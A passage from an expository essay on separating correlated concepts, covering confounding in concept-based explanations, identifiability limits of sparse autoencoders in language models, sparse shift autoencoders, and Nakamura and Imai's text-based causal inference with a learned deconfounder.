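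The "foot length" concept has become half of overall size. It predicts foot length and height equally well, with an R² of 0.75 for each, so it still looks reasonable, and the label is much more accurate. But if someone corrects the foot length by one unit, the predicted height also changes by one unit, when it should not change. If the two factors were uncorrelated, the loss would be 2 for every w, so the model would gain nothing from mixing them.

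In *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (2021), Bahadori and Heckerman studied confounding in such models, where concept labels are correlated with irrelevant information in the observation. They borrowed from instrumental variables, a statistical technique that isolates the part of a variable's variation that a confounder does not affect. They replaced each recorded concept with its expected value given the label, and trained the network to predict this value.

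The method requires the label to be unrelated to the confounder. The two-factor example violates this requirement because C influences both foot length and height. The expected foot length given the label is 0.5·G2, so the corrected "concept" would be only height. The method can remove irrelevant information from a concept, but it cannot separate the concept from a label that shares its cause.

### Identifiability without independent concepts

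The usual guarantees for sparse codes require limits on how many features are active and how much their directions overlap, but they do not require the features to be independent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite a theorem by Donoho and Elad (2003), which guarantees that a sparse code is unique if it has fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active features, where μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions.

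This bound is restrictive for a language model. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 activations per token at each layer. If 32,768 directions share that space, μ is at least 0.02, so the theorem covers at most 25 active features, far fewer than the L0 of about 200 that seemed to work best. Later results allow more features, on the order of 1/μ², but guarantee only local identifiability. The 2003 theorem also assumes that the directions are known, whereas an SAE has to learn them, and correlation causes mixing during that learning.

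Shruti Joshi and colleagues proposed sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs) in 2025. SSAEs learn from pairs of texts that differ in one or more concepts, and they encode the difference between the two texts' activations instead of the activations themselves. According to Mueller and colleagues, these sparse differences are provably identifiable, unlike what ordinary SAEs learn. As with pairs of pictures, it matters which concepts change together within pairs, not how often they occur together in the whole collection.

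In Mueller and colleagues' experiments, the MCC of SSAEs stayed constant up to a correlation of 1 between positive sentiment and science. They also say that no method can separate two completely correlated concepts without further assumptions, so this result must depend on something other than the sentences' labels, such as the choice of pairs. Although the SSAEs' MCC was constant, probes did better up to a correlation of 0.9, and the SSAEs' average steering scores were only between 0.29 and 0.50 for Pythia-70M.

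### Separating a treatment from the rest of a text

Some purposes require only separating one known feature from everything else. In *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, Nakamura and Imai (2026) study how a particular argument in a text affects its readers. Their example uses two surveys of about 2,000 respondents each. Each respondent read a short text combining two or three arguments about the protests in Hong Kong, then rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that the United States should support the protesters.

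The treatment feature W is whether a sentence mentions an earlier American commitment to Hong Kong. The confounding features U are everything else in the text that influences the rating or the later confounding features. People received their texts at random, so no common cause links the text to the reader. But sentences that mention the commitment may also differ in tone or content, and a simple comparison would attribute the effect of these differences to W. "Confounding" here refers to other factors of the text, not to a hidden cause C behind them.

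Nakamura and Imai have a generative language model write or reproduce the texts, and they record its internal representation of each one. A second network uses these representations to learn a summary of U, which they call a deconfounder, and they adjust for it in the analysis. The key assumption is that someone could change W in a sentence without changing U. They prove that W and U must then have factorized support, though the two can still be correlated.

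This condition affects how one defines the treatment. An argument can be added to a text without changing its other content, but changing a text's ideological orientation necessarily changes its wording and arguments, so a treatment defined as orientation has to include them.

The condition can also be used to check the learned summary. Suppose U is a number between 0 and 1, but the network learns U + 0.5·W. The summary then ranges from 0 to 1 without the argument and from 0.5 to 1.5 with it. Some values occur only with the argument or only without it, so the summary fails the check. But a summary that equals U without the argument and 1 − U with it would pass, because it has the same range in both cases, even though adjusting for it would compare texts with different values of U. Nakamura and Imai present the condition only as necessary.

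Unlike the confounder in Wang and Jordan's CAUSAL-REP, U can be an exact function of the text without violating positivity, provided it does not determine W. This condition is harder to meet over several sentences, because the earlier part of a text may almost determine whether the argument comes next. Nakamura and Imai therefore estimate the effect of changing the probability that the argument appears at each position, rather than the effect of always including or always omitting it. Their results from the Hong Kong surveys indicate that the argument's effect depends on where in the text it appears.
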